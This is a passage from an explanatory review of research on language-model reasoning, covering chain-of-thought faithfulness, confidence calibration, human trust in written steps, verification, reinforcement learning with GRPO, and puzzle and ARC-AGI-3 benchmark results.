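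These results can be reconciled with the damage that inserted errors do, because the two kinds of experiment change different things. Valmeekam and colleagues changed the training data. A swapped trace gives no information about the path that follows it, so training on such traces doesn't reward a model for using them. The models in *Fragile Thoughts* learned from text in which intermediate results are usually right, so their training did reward using those results, and a wrong one could mislead them.

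Another result from the maze study fits this explanation. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. A model trained on a mixture may do worse because it can't distinguish useful traces from the others. To test the explanation directly, researchers could insert mistakes into traces while the models are writing them, using both models trained on correct traces and models trained on swapped ones. If the explanation is right, the mistakes should do more harm to the models trained on correct traces.

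It is less clear why irrelevant traces help at all, given that models without traces solved only 10% of the mazes. One possible explanation comes from *State over Tokens* (2025), which describes a model's intermediate tokens as carrying the state of a computation from one pass to the next. That state needn't match what the words mean to a reader. The rows of dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment didn't help LaMDA, but the maze models had 500,000 examples from which to learn to use their extra tokens.

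### Three meanings of "confident"

A model's answer can be confident in three ways that don't always go together:

- **Tone:** the model states the answer firmly, without words such as "perhaps".
- **Stated probability:** the model gives a high figure, such as 95%, when asked how likely the answer is to be right.
- **Agreement:** the model gives the same answer when it answers the question several times.

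DeepSeek-V3 sounded confident about Kalai's birthday but gave three different dates. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did most of the times it was asked whether the salt flat was south of the river.

Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to its answer as it writes. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared this measure with agreement between samples in models that process images and text. Reasoning made agreement a better guide to accuracy in all 16 comparisons, but it made the answer's probability a worse guide in most of them. This is probably because the model only has to copy the result once the chain has stated it, so the final answer becomes very probable whether it is right or wrong. Each new sample starts again from the question and can reach a different result.

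### Written steps and calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, its calibration error is 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

A model that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence gives no hint about which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

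*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that lacked reasoning training. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for the ordinary version. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 71.8%, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference in calibration. The count of 33 is uncertain because the paper's tables give two of the reasoning models identical results on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

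The reasoning models also became better calibrated as their chains went on. Calibration got much worse when Yoon and colleagues removed the parts in which a model considered alternatives or revisited its work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that stated confidence tracked accuracy more closely in reasoning models.

Other studies found that more reasoning made models overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini when it reasoned for longer, and by 2 points for Claude. Calibration also worsened as reasoning grew longer on questions that models got wrong at every length. Accuracy on those questions is always zero, so the increase in error comes entirely from greater confidence in wrong answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models on questions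 designed to mislead, but does not present it as a general law.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is weaker evidence because it tested how well models predict the confidence that climate scientists assigned to statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Longer reasoning led Gemini 2.5 Flash to overestimate the scientists' confidence, but a model can make that mistake and still accurately estimate how reliable its own answers are.

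The two sets of findings partly address different questions. Yoon and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning training, whereas the studies of overconfidence mostly compared shorter and longer chains. A model could benefit from learning to check its work and still become too sure of a wrong answer after a long chain. A model's calibration can also improve and still be poor. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that every model it tested was overconfident, and that preventing models from writing certain phrases improved calibration more than ordinary reasoning did.

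### Confidence on hard and unfamiliar questions

Calibration seems to get worse on difficult questions, where it matters most, although few of these studies controlled what the models had seen in training. On difficult non-mathematical questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.537 and the ordinary version had 0.522, which means their confidence predicted which answers were wrong barely better than chance.

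*DERELAB* (2026) tested reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence therefore scores about 0.90. On easy problems, Gemma-4-31B scored near zero with both short and long chains. On hard ones, its score rose from about 0.04 with short chains to 0.20 with long ones.

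Jeripity Venkata's results come closer to testing unfamiliar questions, because half of them concerned obscure people and things. Models usually rated their confidence at 5 out of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. For obscure subjects, the ratings were slightly higher when a model had known the fact before it saw the false document, but this prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation. The models seemed much better at judging how familiar the subject was than whether they knew the particular fact.

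*CALIBER* (2026) trained models to estimate their chance of success before and after reasoning, with a different training target for each estimate. This improved calibration even on out-of-distribution questions, possibly because the model makes the first estimate before it has written any persuasive steps.

### Whether readers trust the steps

Written steps could help readers find mistakes, but they could also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian university entrance exam. Participants with a high-school education judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group of 25 people saw one kind of explanation. The percentages of wrong answers accepted are calculated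 from the paper's published precision and recall.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 |
| Answer and full chain of thought | 76 | 55 |
| Answer and summary of the chain | 65 | 52 |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75 | 58 |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68 | 47 |

Palod and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that chains of thought persuade readers without informing them. The chains raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, so participants judged more answers correctly with them. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be chance.

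*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the response cited sources.

Readers are less likely to notice a missing step in a chain than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a picture and a short description, with reasoning that was either sound or deliberately flawed. Participants reported an error in 69% of chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 16% of sound chains. A confident tone reduced the odds of reporting an error by about 39% but had no clear effect on how much people trusted the model. Moral judgements have no answer that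 readers can check, so people may be better at spotting errors in arithmetic.

### What catches a wrong answer

Self-consistency takes a majority vote over several answers, which works when most of them are right and the errors differ. If each sample has a 40% chance of giving the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of 25 independent samples is wrong only 15% of the time.

When most samples share an error, voting makes that error more likely in the final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong answer about the salt flat in 63% of attempts. A vote of 25 such samples would be wrong about 91% of the time, and the apparent agreement would make the answer look more reliable. Voting also fails when no two samples agree, as happened on most of GPT-4-Turbo's block-stacking problems.

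A verifier checks the steps themselves. It can be another model or the same model in a new conversation, without the text that led to the mistake. In a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its false claims in Zhang, Press and colleagues' tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught most of its bad steps on the Putnam problems this way, but it also rejected about 7% of its sound ones. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would reject at least one step in 77% of sound 20-step solutions. Weaker verifiers may catch nothing, as happened with DeepSeek V3 on the Putnam problems. Models, like people, find it difficult to spot missing steps, and Park and colleagues found that models detected them much less reliably than contradictions.

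Programs can avoid both the shared errors and the gaps in training. For example, a program that checks block-stacking plans could have picked out any correct plan among GPT-4-Turbo's five attempts, even when all five differed. If each attempt independently had a 24.5% chance of being right, as the score from voting suggests, 75% of problems would have at least one correct plan. The real share would be lower because the model would fail repeatedly on the tallest towers.

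It also matters whether a program checks the written steps or only the final path. The program that checked the A* traces would reject every answer from the models trained on swapped traces, including the 83.3% of paths that were correct. A program that checked only the path would accept those correct paths, but it would not show whether the written steps were sound.

Search can supply facts that a model hasn't learned. In Lacombe and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the scientists' confidence level for 48.7% of statements by reasoning alone and 89.3% with search. Some of that gain may have come from the model finding the original reports, which print the confidence level after each statement.

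Running code removes most arithmetic mistakes, and it usually beat written working in Sprague and colleagues' tests. A calculator would have given 56, not 54, for 42 + 14. But neither checks whether a calculation suits the question, so one based on an invented premise, such as the pump's filling rate, would go uncorrected.

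## Whether training models to reason removes the failure

Unlike checking a finished chain of thought, reinforcement learning changes how a model writes the next one. Since late 2024, it has produced models that solve many problems on which prompting failed. Controlled experiments from 2026 show that a model trained this way can still lack a working method for questions that differ enough from its training problems. How different a question can be before a learned method fails depends heavily on which problems the developers chose for training.

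### Rewarding chains that reach the right answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on fixed solutions by raising the probability of each token in them. If the solutions contain no mistakes, the model gets no examples of recovering from one. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model generates several chains of its own for each problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the chains with correct answers more probable and the others less probable.

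Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, set out the arithmetic for a common version called GRPO. The adjustment for a chain is

A = (R − R̄) / σ

R is the chain's reward, R̄ is the average reward of the chains for that problem, and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards. If a model writes 16 chains, 4 of them reach the right answer, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each chain with a right answer therefore gets an adjustment of +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58.

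Training applies the same adjustment to every token in a chain. If a chain has a bad start, then text identifying the problem, then a new attempt that succeeds, training reinforces the text identifying the problem along with everything else. This should increase the chance of recovery (c in the earlier formula for long chains) and so help with questions that need more steps than the training problems did.

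The same arithmetic means the model can learn only from problems it can already sometimes solve. If all 16 chains fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets at least one success in about 15% of groups of 16, and one with a 0.01% chance does so in about 0.2% of them. A lucky guess also gets the same reward as a sound derivation, as Arcuschin and colleagues pointed out.

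Pang and Wang show that, averaged over many chains, the method still credits each step by how much it changes the chance of a right answer. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 50% earns 0.2. This explains how rewarding only the answer can teach useful steps. But the chances are measured on the training problems, so the result doesn't guarantee that those steps will help elsewhere. Some of the studies that Pang and Wang review found that skills learned this way carry over to new tasks, while others found that reinforcement learning mainly redistributes abilities the original model already had.

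### The first large gain on Blocksworld

OpenAI's o1-preview gave early evidence that training models to reason could fix failures that better prompts had not fixed. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) on 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks. It solved 97.8% without examples in the prompt, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary model.

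The researchers also disguised the problems by replacing the words for the moves with unrelated ones, such as "attack" and "feast". The rules still determined which moves were legal, so a person could translate the problem back. o1-preview's accuracy fell to 52.8% with the unrelated words and to 37.3% with random strings of letters. Ordinary models had scored below 5% with the unrelated words. On 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed shorter plans.

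o1-preview solved over a third of the problems written in random strings, which it would not have done by only matching familiar wording. But it lost 60 points, so it had not fully separated the rules from the wording. It had gained a good deal of general ability at planning with blocks, but its success still depended on how the problem looked and how long the plan was.

### The collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking*

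In June 2025, Apple researchers published a much harsher assessment of reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. N disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
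- **Checker Jumping:** red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. N checkers of each colour take (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** the model rearranges stacks of blocks, as in Blocksworld.

A program checked every move. Ordinary models did better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles but worse on medium ones. Beyond some size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit. The researchers conclude that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

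On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early in its chain and then went on to explore wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the right solution late. On the hardest, it never found the right solution, and it often settled on an early wrong attempt and used up the rest of its chain on it.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days and argued that the experiments had mostly measured how long an answer a model could or would write. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a list of moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000, more than a model with a 64,000-token limit can produce. Someone repeating the test on Twitter had also found that a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

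This objection does not hold for the collapse itself, because a solution for 8 disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the reply assumed that models wrote out the full list of moves at every step, which would have exhausted the token limit at around 7 disks and matched the results. Lawsen withdrew that assumption after readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list, and now suggests that models stop too early because they estimate their own limits incorrectly.

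Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the study counted models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. He also noticed that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest plan, which is much harder to find than just a valid one, although the checker accepted any valid plan.

In another test, he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs were correct. He ran too few trials to draw firm statistical conclusions. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can work through the moves itself, because textbooks have printed that program for decades and a model can reproduce it without tracking the disks.

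Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025, removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They wrote that the larger River Crossing puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure, and that models had mostly failed already at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings.

### Repeating the puzzles with another model

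*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the two disputed puzzles, with ten trials for each size. For Tower of Hanoi, each prompt asked for only a few moves, starting from the position the previous answer had reached. Although each answer was short, the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled from 4 disks onwards. Their moves were mostly legal, but they went back and forth without reaching the goal.

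The results on solvable River Crossing puzzles were very different from Apple's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with any puzzle that used a two-person boat, including the 11-move puzzle with three pairs. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. As long as the model moves whole pairs, it can't break the rule, because nobody is separated from their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works. The model has to search for an order of crossings, and most orders lead to a dead end.

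### How much of the collapse is accumulated error

A small, steady error rate would also produce a sudden collapse on Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows the chance of a list of moves without mistakes, using the earlier formula for independent errors, pⁿ.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
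| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, three more disks reduce its accuracy from 73% to 8%, even though its reasoning hasn't changed. Its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average. Shojaee and colleagues report that with 10 disks, models typically made their first mistake within roughly the first 100 moves.

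They reject this explanation for two reasons. First, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always picked its most probable token. That rules out random sampling as the cause, but a model's most probable token can also be wrong. The second, stronger reason is that models also failed on the 24-move Checker Jumping puzzle with four checkers of each colour and on the 11-move crossing. For its success rate to fall to even 10% on 11 moves, a model would have to get about one move in five wrong.

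Models given the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The instructions should have helped if the models had lacked a method. They may instead have known roughly what to do but lost track while doing it, which could also explain GPT-4-Turbo's errors on long arithmetic expressions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, which avoids long outputs, but a model can still lose track, and a single mistake in any request spoils the whole solution.

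A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. It was also nearly perfect on Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves, but failed River Crossing puzzles that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models had probably seen them less often. This coverage explanation fits poorly with the paper's references to fundamental barriers, because developers can add examples.

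The paper establishes that leading reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple procedure for a few hundred moves, even when they were given the procedure. It doesn't rule out that reasoning models can overcome this limitation. Gemini 2.5 Pro already solved the short crossing that Shojaee and colleagues use to defend their conclusion.

### A method that disappears on new problems

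Pang and Wang ran the reinforcement learning themselves, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to control what the model practised. In each problem, the model gets the code for a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find several inputs that produce a given output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, using the first digit as the one after the last. For the output "22", the inputs 20, 31 and 42 all work.

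A model can solve such a problem by derivation, which means choosing a digit or two and calculating the rest from the function, or by enumeration, which means guessing whole strings and checking them. Five digits allow 100,000 possible strings, so enumeration soon becomes impractical unless many of the strings are correct.

The model trained on 18 functions whose outputs each have several possible inputs. The training outputs had four to six digits, and each problem required finding two inputs. On six new functions of the same kind, the model scored about 91% and used derivation in 85% of its chains. It still scored above 80% when a problem required finding three to six inputs.

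The hardest test used functions that make the string one digit longer or shorter, which none of the training functions did. The model's score fell to 6%, and it used derivation in only 48% of its chains. In most of its failures, it kept trying strings in a loop until it reached its token limit. Earlier sections described confident wrong answers, but here the model often gave no answer.

The researchers then replaced half of the training problems with ones that have a single correct input. These are less like the test problems, which ask for several inputs, but guessing is almost useless on them. Reinforcement learning therefore favours derivation more strongly. Over three runs, the average score on the length-changing functions rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, and the share of derivations rose from 48% to 93%. Adding more functions of the original kind didn't produce a similar improvement, so variety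 alone doesn't explain the gain.

Even so, the model needed more than derivation to answer correctly. After the mixed training, it derived its answers in more than 90% of its chains of thought but earned less than a quarter of the marks. When the researchers raised the share of single-answer problems to three quarters, the model derived its answers more often but scored lower, partly because it made more mistakes applying the method.

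One of those mistakes is a clear case of an improvised answer. The model had to find inputs for which a function outputs 119641. The function adds up the input's digits one at a time, keeps only the last digit of the running total, and outputs the last digit of its square at each step. The model worked out the first few totals, wrote that it would solve for the others "similarly", and gave 102864 and 926844. These inputs produce 119191 and 119519, which match the target's first three digits. The model showed no work for the rest. Carrying the same method through gives 102141, which produces the target.

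Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a chain would use derivation. The classifier did better than chance on the model with the original training before that model had written any reasoning, but on the model with mixed training it did so only after the point in the chain where the model analyses the function. The model with the original training may therefore have been choosing a method before it had examined the problem, although this correlation can't prove it.

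The choice of model limits how far these results apply. The researchers also tried Qwen3-4B-Instruct but set it aside because it reached 97.8% on the familiar kind of problem after only 20 rounds of training, which left too little to study. They don't report whether it failed on the length-changing functions. The collapse may be typical of models that are only just able to learn the training problems.

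### Why easy problems help with hard ones

A model learns nothing from a group of chains of thought that all fail, so training it only on hard problems may not improve it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a very simple model and task. The input lists the links of two separate chains of n points, in any order, and gives a starting point. The model has to find the end of the chain that contains the starting point, and the reward depends only on the final answer.

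At first the model follows the right link slightly more often than it goes backwards, and it sometimes jumps to the other chain. If the start is one link from the end, a good first step leads straight to a reward. If the start is far from the end, the model will almost certainly jump at some point. After that it is equally likely to finish at either end, so the reward depends very little on whether the first step was good.

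The researchers prove two results from this, for examples that are either sufficiently short or sufficiently long:

- If a fixed share c of the training examples start within a fixed distance of the end, the model learns to follow the right link with probability at least 1 − ε at every step. The training time this takes grows in proportion to n² / (cε²).
- If every example needs at least some fixed fraction of n steps, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

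In the favourable case, the model also succeeds from starting points further away than any in training. The guarantee applies to each step separately, so errors can still add up over a long chain. A smaller ε also requires more training. The proof covers a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention, trained under idealised conditions.

Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the idea on real language models with systems of equations. A small invented example is x = 4, y = x + 3, z = 2y, where the model has to find z. Harder levels require more of these calculations. The table gives accuracy on the hardest level for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and for a small model that the researchers had first trained on written solutions to easier problems.

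| Levels in reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, level 15 (%) | Small model, level 20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Easier levels only (1–10 or 1–17) | 91.6 | 78.7 |

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did far better on level 15 after training on levels 1 to 10 than after training on level 15. The paper describes training on hard problems alone as failing entirely, which is too strong for a score of 52.9%. But easy problems also helped in an extra test that kept the number of levels and the share of the hardest problems the same. Very easy problems alone were not enough.

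In a version where the equations form a single line, 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the line back from the question and then calculated forwards, although the reward did not specify this method. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a procedure that works on longer problems than those in training, at least from 10 levels to 15. But the harder levels used the same operations, so they don't test a step the model had never learned.

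### Larger maps and unfamiliar routes

*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) shows how a test of longer problems can miss a gap in coverage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 maps, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 squares, on which a player has to reach a treasure without falling into a lake. They then tested it on maps of up to 10 by 10. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so their results show what imitation can achieve.

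The format of the steps greatly affected the results. On larger maps with the treasure further away than in training, the model scored 83% when each step described the next move and then listed the current coordinates. It scored 9% with the description alone and 7% with no steps. The coordinates track the player's position, much like the record of the current string in Liang and colleagues' task.

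On most random maps, the shortest route needs only two directions, such as right and down. The researchers also made maps where every shortest route needs three or four, because the player has to go round obstacles. The table shows the percentage of maps solved with the best format and with one that writes out an A* search.

| Maps | Description and coordinates | A* search |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes seen in training | 95 | 98 |
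| Larger | 92 | 89 |
| Larger, three directions needed | 22 | 48 |
| Larger, four directions needed | 2 | 17 |
| Larger, four directions, after 1,000 more maps of that kind | 36 | 55 |

The model had learned to extend familiar routes, but testing it only on larger maps would have suggested that it had learned to find routes in general. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on River Crossing with 100 pairs than with five. Writing out a search helped the model with unfamiliar routes, but it still didn't apply the method to every map, even though the method works on all of them.

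Narrow imitation can also make a model worse. Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model, solved 78% of the larger maps with distant treasures without any training on these maps. It solved 50% after training on descriptions and coordinates, and 83% after training on A* searches. The larger Qwen3.5-4B solved only 26% before training. It is odd that the larger model did worse, so there is reason for some caution about these figures.

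Neuhaus and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning on this task, which used a model that reasons only in images. The model solved 75% of maps of familiar sizes after imitation and 92% after reinforcement learning. They couldn't test it on larger maps because its developers had not released it.

### Games with unexplained rules

The controlled studies use small models, and the leading models of 2026 have far more varied training. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests these leading models on interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6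 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games.

These gains suggest that models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. The verified scores come from games the foundation keeps private, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain them. A player also has to revise its idea of the rules when a move has an unexpected effect, a kind of recovery that models never learned from worked examples in a prompt.

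The scores can't show how different the games were from what the models saw in training. Developers can build many similar games and run reinforcement learning on them, since a program can check whether the player has won. A model trained this way might have learned how to explore an unknown game, or the kinds of rules that designers of such games tend to use. The three models also differ in size and design, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

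GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The model's training was the same in both tests, so at least part of what had looked like a limit on its reasoning was difficulty keeping track of a long game. The same may have been true on Tower of Hanoi.

Wider coverage and better generalisation can both contribute to such gains. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' experiment, adding easy problems widened coverage and also enabled the model to solve harder ones that it had never practised. In Pang and Wang's, training problems that looked less like the test helped more than problems that looked more like it. A developer could separate the two effects by training one copy of a model with interactive games and another without them, then testing both on games with a kind of rule that was in neither copy's training.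 If only the copy trained on games did well, it would have learned something general about exploring from them. If both did well, the ability would have come from the rest of their training. If both failed, high scores on ARC-AGI-3 would depend more on coverage than they appear to.
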